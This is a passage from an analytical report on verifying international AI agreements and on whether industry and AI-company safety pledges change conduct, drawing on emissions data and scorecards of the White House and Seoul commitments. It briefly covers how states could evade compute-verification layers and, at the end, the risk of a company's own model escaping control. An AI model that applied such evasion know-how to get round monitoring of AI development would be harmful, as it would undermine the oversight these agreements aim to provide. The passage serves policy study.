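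The simplest proposal is to count chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare the chips with a register and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately, although it would expose the location and size of each site. Servers around the world could instead verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies. That would reveal less, but it needs chips that a government can't tamper with.

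Governments could also require developers to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors would account for each chip's time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can prove what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, only 0.2 million are unexplained, too few for a forbidden run that needs 2 million. But twelve such data centres would have 2.4 million unexplained chip-hours in total, enough for such a run, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across all of them.

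Proving what the chips did is harder. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust, but they would have to handle the developer's code and data, and no such data centre was available when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. Another option is to restrict the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code, and Scher and Thiergart expect that minor changes to existing technology would be enough.

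Hardware-based guarantees would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its activity against the rules and report only whether it complied. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rivals could trust such a device when either might have built in a secret weakness. For example, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. An international body would also closely examine a random sample of finished devices. If it sampled one in a thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the chance of sampling that one is 0.1 percent. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

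The least technical methods rely on people. Inspectors could interview staff, and governments could protect employees who report violations. Both methods are nearly ready, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are or how well they lie. Interviews could also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

### Which motives fit which checks

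The table uses the three motives to predict which of these proposed checks parties would accept, since no government has yet had to accept or refuse most of them in a treaty.

| Check | Stability motive | Rival-constraint motive | Reputation motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Accept, unless the sites hold military secrets | Accept if the rival probably has hidden chips | Accept, because a visit is cheap and easy to publicise |
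| Declaring training runs | Accept if the rival does too | Refuse if ahead, accept if behind | Accept, especially if nobody checks the declarations |
| Repeating declared work | Accept only if code and data stay secret | Refuse if its lead depends on its methods | Refuse, because the public would hardly notice the effort |
| Hardware guarantees | Accept once it trusts the design | Accept if they bind the rival's chips as tightly | Accept only if customers or regulators ask for them |
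| Interviews and whistleblowers | Accept, with limits on what staff may disclose | Refuse if the rival's staff would be less candid | Refuse, because an embarrassing story might leak |

A party's response to the second check may depend more on its position in the race than on its intentions. Daley points out that advance warning of training runs would help a country that is behind, while a leader that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to give it. The country that is behind might look more cooperative only because it has less to reveal. If it later took the lead, it might stop supporting inspections.

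A party that cares about its reputation may also prefer a check it controls, such as an auditor it hires itself. Its acceptance would then reveal little about whether it planned to comply, because a party that planned to cheat could accept the same check.

A negotiator could learn more by offering several checks that are equally good at catching violations but reveal different information than by offering only one. An honest party with military secrets might refuse inspectors but accept a sealed device, while another honest party might distrust the device and prefer inspectors. A party that rejected every option would deserve more suspicion, though it might still have an honest objection to each.

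### Whether anyone can verify AI

Sceptics doubt that any of these checks would address the real danger. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, such as neutron emissions from a warhead. They say that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, and that examining models' internal workings does not yet give conclusive enough results. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a training run below an agreed limit may also produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

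Baker and colleagues partly address this by splitting inspection into two steps. Inspectors would first establish which models, data and code a developer had used, and could then run whatever tests the agreement required. They propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. If each layer independently had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one would catch it.

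A determined government would try to defeat several layers at once. If it used unregistered chips in a secret data centre, devices attached to registered chips would not detect the work. Only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence would remain, and the combined chance of detection would fall to 66 percent. The designers therefore also want to track chips from the factory. Few companies can make the chips, which makes tracking more practical.

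Baker and colleagues accept that a government could probably evade the technical layers until engineers have developed and tested them much further. They also accept that verifying compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule makes AI safe. Their proposals are therefore a better answer to the claim that nobody could catch a secret training run than to the claim that nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

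More capable monitoring could make agreement harder. Daley warns that AI tools that find violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records a rival stored years earlier. A government that fears this may offer less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more data. Some laboratory work suggests that engineers can measure and reduce such leaks in narrow tasks, but Daley considers protection against a determined state unproven.

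How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

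## Industry pledges before AI: what the emissions data showed

Chemical plants in the United States have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, whether or not their owners have promised to cut them. Researchers can therefore measure companies' emissions after a voluntary pledge and compare them with those of companies that made none. This is seldom possible for arms control, where much of the conduct is secret, or for a treaty that nearly every state has joined. The data are imperfect because each plant prepares its own report.

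Motives are harder to observe, but researchers often know when each company joined and what pressure it was under at the time. An analyst could use these facts to forecast compliance without circular reasoning, because they are visible before the company has had much chance to comply.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt the Responsible Care code. The association said the code would improve members' environmental and safety performance, which would in turn improve public opinion of the industry.

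This is a reputation motive, but the association was speaking for companies that may have had other motives. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers unsafe.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code with more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the industry association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

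The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its kind. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were companies that were larger, better known or more dependent on chemicals. These companies had the most to gain from a better public image.

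After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, measured against similar plants. The difference was about a tenth of the typical variation in a company's yearly improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither method gave any sign that the code had helped.

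Members reduced their pollution as the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. But non-members cut theirs about 11 percentage points a year faster than before 1990, and members only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, membership protected companies from scrutiny that might have made them comply.

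Perhaps members reported their emissions more carefully, or had plants that were harder to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the second possibility by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. They used data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow faces pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it becomes more likely to join Responsible Care, and joining enrols all its plants, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less, so if plants like it become cleaner, Responsible Care is probably the cause. The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey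 and then used it in Louisiana regardless of Responsible Care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore better established than the size of the increase.

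### What auditors changed

The Responsible Care code also became shallower over time, although its text hardly changed, because companies could comply with more of it just by obeying the law. Government regulation covered 13 percent of the activities in the original code in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to a preliminary version of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

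From 2005 the association required members to hire independent auditors, who visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. The auditors checked that the company had a system for setting and meeting environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions.

The preliminary results, from 4,169 plants between 1996 and 2010, were mixed. After certification began, members' air emissions fell by about 49,000 pounds a year per plant relative to non-members', but the percentage change did not differ significantly. Member plants had released more than twice as much on average, so an equal percentage cut would remove more pounds from them. Certification may have helped a little, but these results don't show that it made a failing programme successful.

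### Early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge programme is a better test of motive because companies could join at different times. The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set it up to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Each utility chose its own target, and could miss it or leave without penalty. The industry was open about its reasons. The president of its main trade association promised to continue such voluntary programmes "while opposing government and international mandates".

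In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 large utilities. They defined early joiners as those that signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiating the rules. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998.

| Group | Utilities | Political pressure | Earlier spending on air pollution controls | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, 1996–2000 |
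|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | Highest | Highest | Lower than non-members |
| Late joiners | 21 | Similar to non-members | Lowest | No significant difference from non-members |
| Non-members | 49 | Similar to late joiners | In between | (Basis for comparison) |

Members as a whole did no better than non-members, so an evaluation that ignored timing would have missed the difference between the two groups.

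The size of the difference is hard to believe. In the model, a utility with average emissions of 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 would have cut them by 70 percent, to 0.204 tons, by 2000 if it had joined early. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a decrease of 14.1 percent, which fits their figures only as a yearly average over five years. The model also compares emission levels, not each utility's change since joining. It adjusts for fuel and for spending on pollution controls, but early joiners may have been cleaner from the start in ways it doesn't capture.

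There is some evidence that late joiners cared about their image, though it doesn't show that early joiners cared about the climate. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Other utilities could avoid such criticism by signing. In October 1996 the government announced that members' pledges already amounted to almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally. A company that joined after that might have assumed nobody would notice if it didn't contribute.

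However, the early joiners also had the most to gain from persuading politicians that regulation was unnecessary. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to be among the largest sellers of electricity in their state and to belong to the trade association. In this case, early joining may be a sign that utilities faced more political scrutiny and cared more about their reputation, rather than a sign of sincerity.

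Some utilities may also have joined early to constrain their rivals. A utility that had already paid for cleaner equipment would gain if its competitors had to do the same. The government had also suggested that early cuts might earn credit towards any future legal limit, which gave cleaner companies a financial reason to record their reductions quickly. A utility with any of these motives would join early and have low emissions.

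Timing is therefore not a fair test of motive, because several motives lead to the same prediction. The same is true of the order in which AI companies joined the White House pledge. Timing may still help with forecasting. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which early adopters also performed better. But King and Lenox found little such difference between the founding members of Responsible Care and those that joined later.

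The early joiners tolerated members who did nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that this was because the programme needed wide participation to survive. Their explanation fits the experiments in which voluntary programmes reduced the demand for regulation only when nearly every company had joined.

### The Global Compact

Companies can easily join the United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000. The chief executive writes a letter supporting principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. The company must then publish an annual progress report, which the Compact does not verify. Until 2009, a company could go four years without submitting a report before losing its membership. The Compact's director said it had kept the barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

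In theory, such a low barrier should let in companies that want praise without changing much. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this with 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 were members. They had no single measure that covered both emissions and human rights, so they used ratings from financial analysts, who listed each company's "strengths", such as recycling programmes and human rights policies, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste and labour disputes.

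Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than the others. Berliner and Prakash then compared how each company's ratings changed after joining with how non-members' ratings changed over the same years. Members' strengths increased by about 1.5 standard deviations more than non-members' did, and their concerns by about 0.7 more. Members had apparently adopted more policies while their actual problems got worse.

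This is close to what theory predicts, which is that a party seeking reputation will publish the safety report and ignore the limit that nobody can see. Other researchers have found that the environmental concerns in these ratings track real pollution, whereas the strengths do not. But analysts may have examined members more closely and so found more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash tried to adjust for this with a separate model, but it couldn't also account for every lasting difference between companies. The result rests on only 42 members, so it is weaker evidence than the data on chemical plants.

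### When the audience changed its mind

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance faced a situation that none of these studies covered, in which its members' audience turned against the pledge itself. The alliance began with UN backing in April 2021, when investors, campaigners and many governments were urging banks to act on climate change. Its members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and more than 140 banks eventually joined.

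In the United States, Republican officials soon began to investigate members, and some argued that the alliance was an illegal boycott of oil and gas companies. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By early January the other five of the six largest American banks had left, and large Canadian banks followed within weeks. The remaining members loosened the alliance's temperature goal in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation.

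A party that joined for its reputation would be expected to withdraw openly when its audience comes to dislike the agreement, and the American banks did so. The order of departure also fits this motive, since the first to leave were in the country where politics had changed most. Joining early did not predict remaining a member. Citigroup and Bank of America were founding members, and JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs joined about six months later, but all four left within five weeks of one another.

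But the banks may have left for other reasons. Membership had become a legal risk, which could drive out even a bank that sincerely wanted to cut emissions. After the American banks left, a European bank with a stability motive would also have had less reason to stay, because its competitors were no longer bound. Several banks said they would keep their own climate targets after leaving, so only data on their later lending could show whether their conduct changed.

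### Programmes that worked better

Responsible Care itself may have succeeded in preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years as their pollution study and found that membership reduced accidents. The motive for joining was the same, but the incentives differed. An explosion makes the news and destroys the company's own property, whereas few people notice a gradual increase in emissions. A single score for a company's compliance would hide the difference between its accident and emissions records.

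Researchers agree less about the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) note that one study found significant reductions, but according to another, these disappear after adjusting for changes over time unrelated to membership. Their own results supported the view that the programme had worked.

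ISO 14001 requires outside audits. The two most systematic studies that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed found that certified plants cut pollution more than others, but Berliner and Prakash list studies from Britain and the United States that found no improvement. Audits therefore don't guarantee better conduct, perhaps because auditors under ISO 14001, as under the later version of Responsible Care, check a company's management system and not its emissions.

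Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe programmes with stronger incentives. In Mexico, a company certified as clean can delay inspections and possible fines. In Japan and Europe, regulators can threaten stricter rules if companies don't volunteer. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises Andrew King's similar view that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, more often use outsiders to check compliance, and give members a way to revise the rules.

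The nuclear industry's programme had most of these features. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the programme highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The institute did this twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In the compliance condition, both p and L were high, so a company had good reason to comply whatever its motive for joining.

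The nuclear industry also had few companies and little economic competition, which made cooperation easier. Its programme is the one most often cited as a success, but it is one of the hardest to test because nearly every operator joined at about the same time, leaving researchers no group of non-members for comparison.

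## Scoring AI companies against their pledges

AI companies file nothing like the yearly emissions reports of American chemical plants, so researchers have to judge whether the companies kept their safety pledges mostly from what they choose to publish. The two pledges researchers have studied most closely are one the White House arranged in 2023 and one companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

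### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledge in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The pledge contained eight commitments. Companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

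Nobody had the job of monitoring the pledge, and breaking it carried no penalty. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the pledge also did not explain how the results of red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and arguably still comply.

### How researchers scored the companies

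*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scores 16 companies on each. The team gathered policies, technical reports, blog posts and other documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and news reports. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents were inadequate or the team found none.

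Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' rate was only about midway between that and full agreement. The whole team discussed the other 117 indicators until they agreed.

The scoring was fairly generous where the pledge was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. But Salesforce got no point for its bug bounty because it didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

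The average score was about 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. The paper counts Palantir among the 11 but gives it full marks for this commitment in the detailed results. Using the detailed score would raise the average to 23 percent and leave ten companies at zero.

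The averages below follow the detailed results.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Joined July 2023 (7) | Joined September 2023 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Applying AI to society's problems | 35% | 43% | 33% |
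| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 69% | 45% |

The companies that signed in July scored higher on every commitment than those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains this, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suggest that the July group's existing business practices fitted the pledge better, which would be a selection effect.

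Inflection, the exception among the July signatories, scored 37 percent, below the September average. Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, so it may have lacked the capacity to do more. The other six averaged 74 percent. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and none of the September signatories did. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of joining early from that of being a leading developer. The utilities' climate programme presents a similar problem, because its early joiners also faced the most political pressure.

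### Who published a safety framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess severe risks and set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is deeper than the White House pledge because it could keep a company from releasing a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a provision that works like an adjustment clause lets it change its approach if it publicly explains why.

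Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would do all this, by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The table combines the original list of signatories with *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
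| Draft at the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published by about March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Companies stopped publishing frameworks soon after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, still counted only twelve frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

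All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. Again, the leading developers did better, but they also had more staff for the work, and some already had a framework when they signed.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise. They included Meta, even though it had published its framework on time. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic.

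The frameworks also left companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent, Cohere 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have promised more than they did. But the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text and measure what companies wrote, so a low score isn't evidence of a breach.

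### The 2026 grades

The most recent comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Scores are on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Grade | Score | Seoul commitments |
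|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Signed, no framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Not signed |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Not signed |
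| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Signed, no framework published |

The five signatories that published a framework scored 1.78 on average. The two that signed but didn't publish one averaged 0.61, about the same as the two that never signed (0.67). Signing alone therefore predicted little. But the comparison is partly circular, because the frameworks were among the things the experts graded, and one indicator covers the Seoul commitments. Two companies are also too few for a reliable average.

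The index measures more than whether companies kept their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none had pledged to do. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, although the outside experts did the grading.

Rankings can also change quickly. Meta rose from sixth place in the winter 2025 edition to fourth in the next, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Their reasons for signing in 2024 had not changed, so those reasons alone can't explain the changes in rank. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

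### Visible and hidden promises

If a company signs for its reputation, we would expect it to keep the promises its audience can check and neglect the others. We can test this by dividing the White House commitments by how easily an outsider could notice a breach. Public reporting, marking AI-generated content, rewards for reporting flaws, research on AI's risks to society and work on society's problems are fairly visible. Red-teaming, sharing information and protecting model weights mostly happen in private. Scores average 56 percent on the visible commitments and 37 percent on the private ones, as the reputation motive predicts.

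The individual indicators fit less well. A company has to advertise a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, for it to work, yet the average score for bounties was only 34 percent. None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been good publicity. Six of the original Seoul signatories never published a framework for severe risks, although anyone could see that it was missing. In the compliance condition, p was close to 1 for these promises, but L may have been close to zero, perhaps because few people looked.

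Companies were also selective about what they published. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. Both are public reporting, so the difference probably has more to do with g, the cost or embarrassment a company avoids by staying silent.

An audience may also notice a safety measure without noticing its limits. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, thought such programmes arguably complied because the pledge was so vague.

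Journalists have provided one piece of evidence on private promises that doesn't depend on what companies disclose. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute this access. The public would not have known without that reporting. This supports the reputation prediction, though the companies may have been negotiating over security or may not have had a suitable model to release.

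### Broken promises and undisclosed ones

The gap between visible and private commitments has a serious weakness as evidence, because the scores record only what companies disclose. Suppose a fraction c of companies keep a promise and a fraction d of those publish proof. If no company publishes false proof, the average score is

score = c × d

For public reporting, d, the share of kept promises that companies disclose, is 1, because the promise is to publish. A score of 64 percent therefore means that companies did 64 percent of what the indicators cover. For weight security, a score of 17 percent could mean that companies kept 17 percent of their promises and disclosed all of those, or that every company kept its promises and few disclosed it. Companies might therefore have kept their security promises better than their reporting promises, despite the lower score.

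Companies can most easily defend their silence on security, because a detailed account of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security. Under the Seoul text, companies need not make disclosures that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, but they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Public reporting was also the only White House commitment that required companies to publish anything.

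A zero is therefore stronger evidence of a broken promise for some promises than for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies keep a given promise. If only a third of those companies would publish evidence of good security, a company that scores zero on security still has a 40 percent chance of having kept its promise. For a bug bounty, that chance falls to 9 percent if 90 percent of the companies that keep the promise would publish the details.

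A company can also get a zero because the promise hardly applies to it. Some signatories largely do not develop their own models, so they have few weights to protect. For the promise on marking content, however, companies that made no audio or visual models got full marks. The average was 92 percent with those companies included and 84 percent among the eight that did make such models. This difference in scoring widens the gap between visible and private commitments for reasons unrelated to motive.

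On secrecy, Wang and colleagues reasonably reply that companies can disclose something without taking an unacceptable risk, since each security indicator was met by at least one company. For example, Anthropic has revealed that it has an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft have described secure research environments. Disclosing that such measures exist gives a thief little help. Complete silence is therefore some evidence of neglect, but only weak evidence if companies see nothing to gain from speaking.

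Companies' openness also changes over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the average score on a separate transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that, among six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to the bottom two places. If researchers repeated the White House scoring now, some companies might do worse without having changed how they protect or test their models. The Future of Life Institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and does not try to grade spending on weight security.

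### What would tell them apart

The most direct solution is for an auditor to examine all the signatories, or a random sample, in confidence and publish only whether each one passed. This would measure c without revealing to thieves how the defences work, and comparing the results with the public scores would give d. The auditor could not rely on volunteers, because the companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones with good security.

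For weight security, the auditor could also hire specialists to try to steal a decoy file under controlled conditions. This would test the protection itself rather than a written description of it. Records of past thefts would help less, since a company with poor security may not have noticed them. For information sharing, governments could confirm which companies had given them access to models and when, without revealing what their own tests found.

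Auditors would need clearer promises to check. In February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When Model Republic asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). More disclosure would not settle this dispute, which is about what the promise meant.

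To learn whether a pledge changed anything, researchers would also need to know when each practice began. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months of signing what they have done and what they would not have done without the pledge. Newer laws make a pledge's effect harder to identify. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a framework published today may reflect a legal duty more than a voluntary promise.

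To test the reputation motive, researchers would have to combine audits with earlier evidence of why each company signed. Companies that signed mainly for approval should have a larger gap between their visible and hidden conduct than companies that signed because they feared a dangerous race.

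## What AI companies say they want, and what their own rules allow

Unlike the US government with SALT, AI companies have not opened their internal papers to historians. To learn why a company signed a safety pledge, an analyst has to rely on its published reasons, its own rules and revisions to them, and its positions on proposed laws. These documents are dated, so they can show whether a company stated a motive before it acted. Identifying its actual motive is harder, because companies with different motives may publish the same statements.

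### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

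Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and said that its own adoption might depend on what the others did.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lists measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and promises to do more in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

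| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
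| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless or secretive, which may be the most common situation. Suppose six competitors are close behind, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence of good safety from each. If those chances are independent, it would have evidence for all six only 26 percent of the time. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

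A company that fears a dangerous race has good reasons to make its promises conditional. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a weapon, and one company's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards, most of the 90 can use that instead. The first company still pays for its safeguards but prevents little harm. Anthropic makes a different argument, that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

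These arguments don't apply to the danger of a company's own model escaping its control, because a competitor's carelessness does nothing to reduce that harm. A company that wrote an adjustment clause only for these reasons might relax its rules against misuse or its promise to pause, but would have no reason to relax its control over models it was already running.

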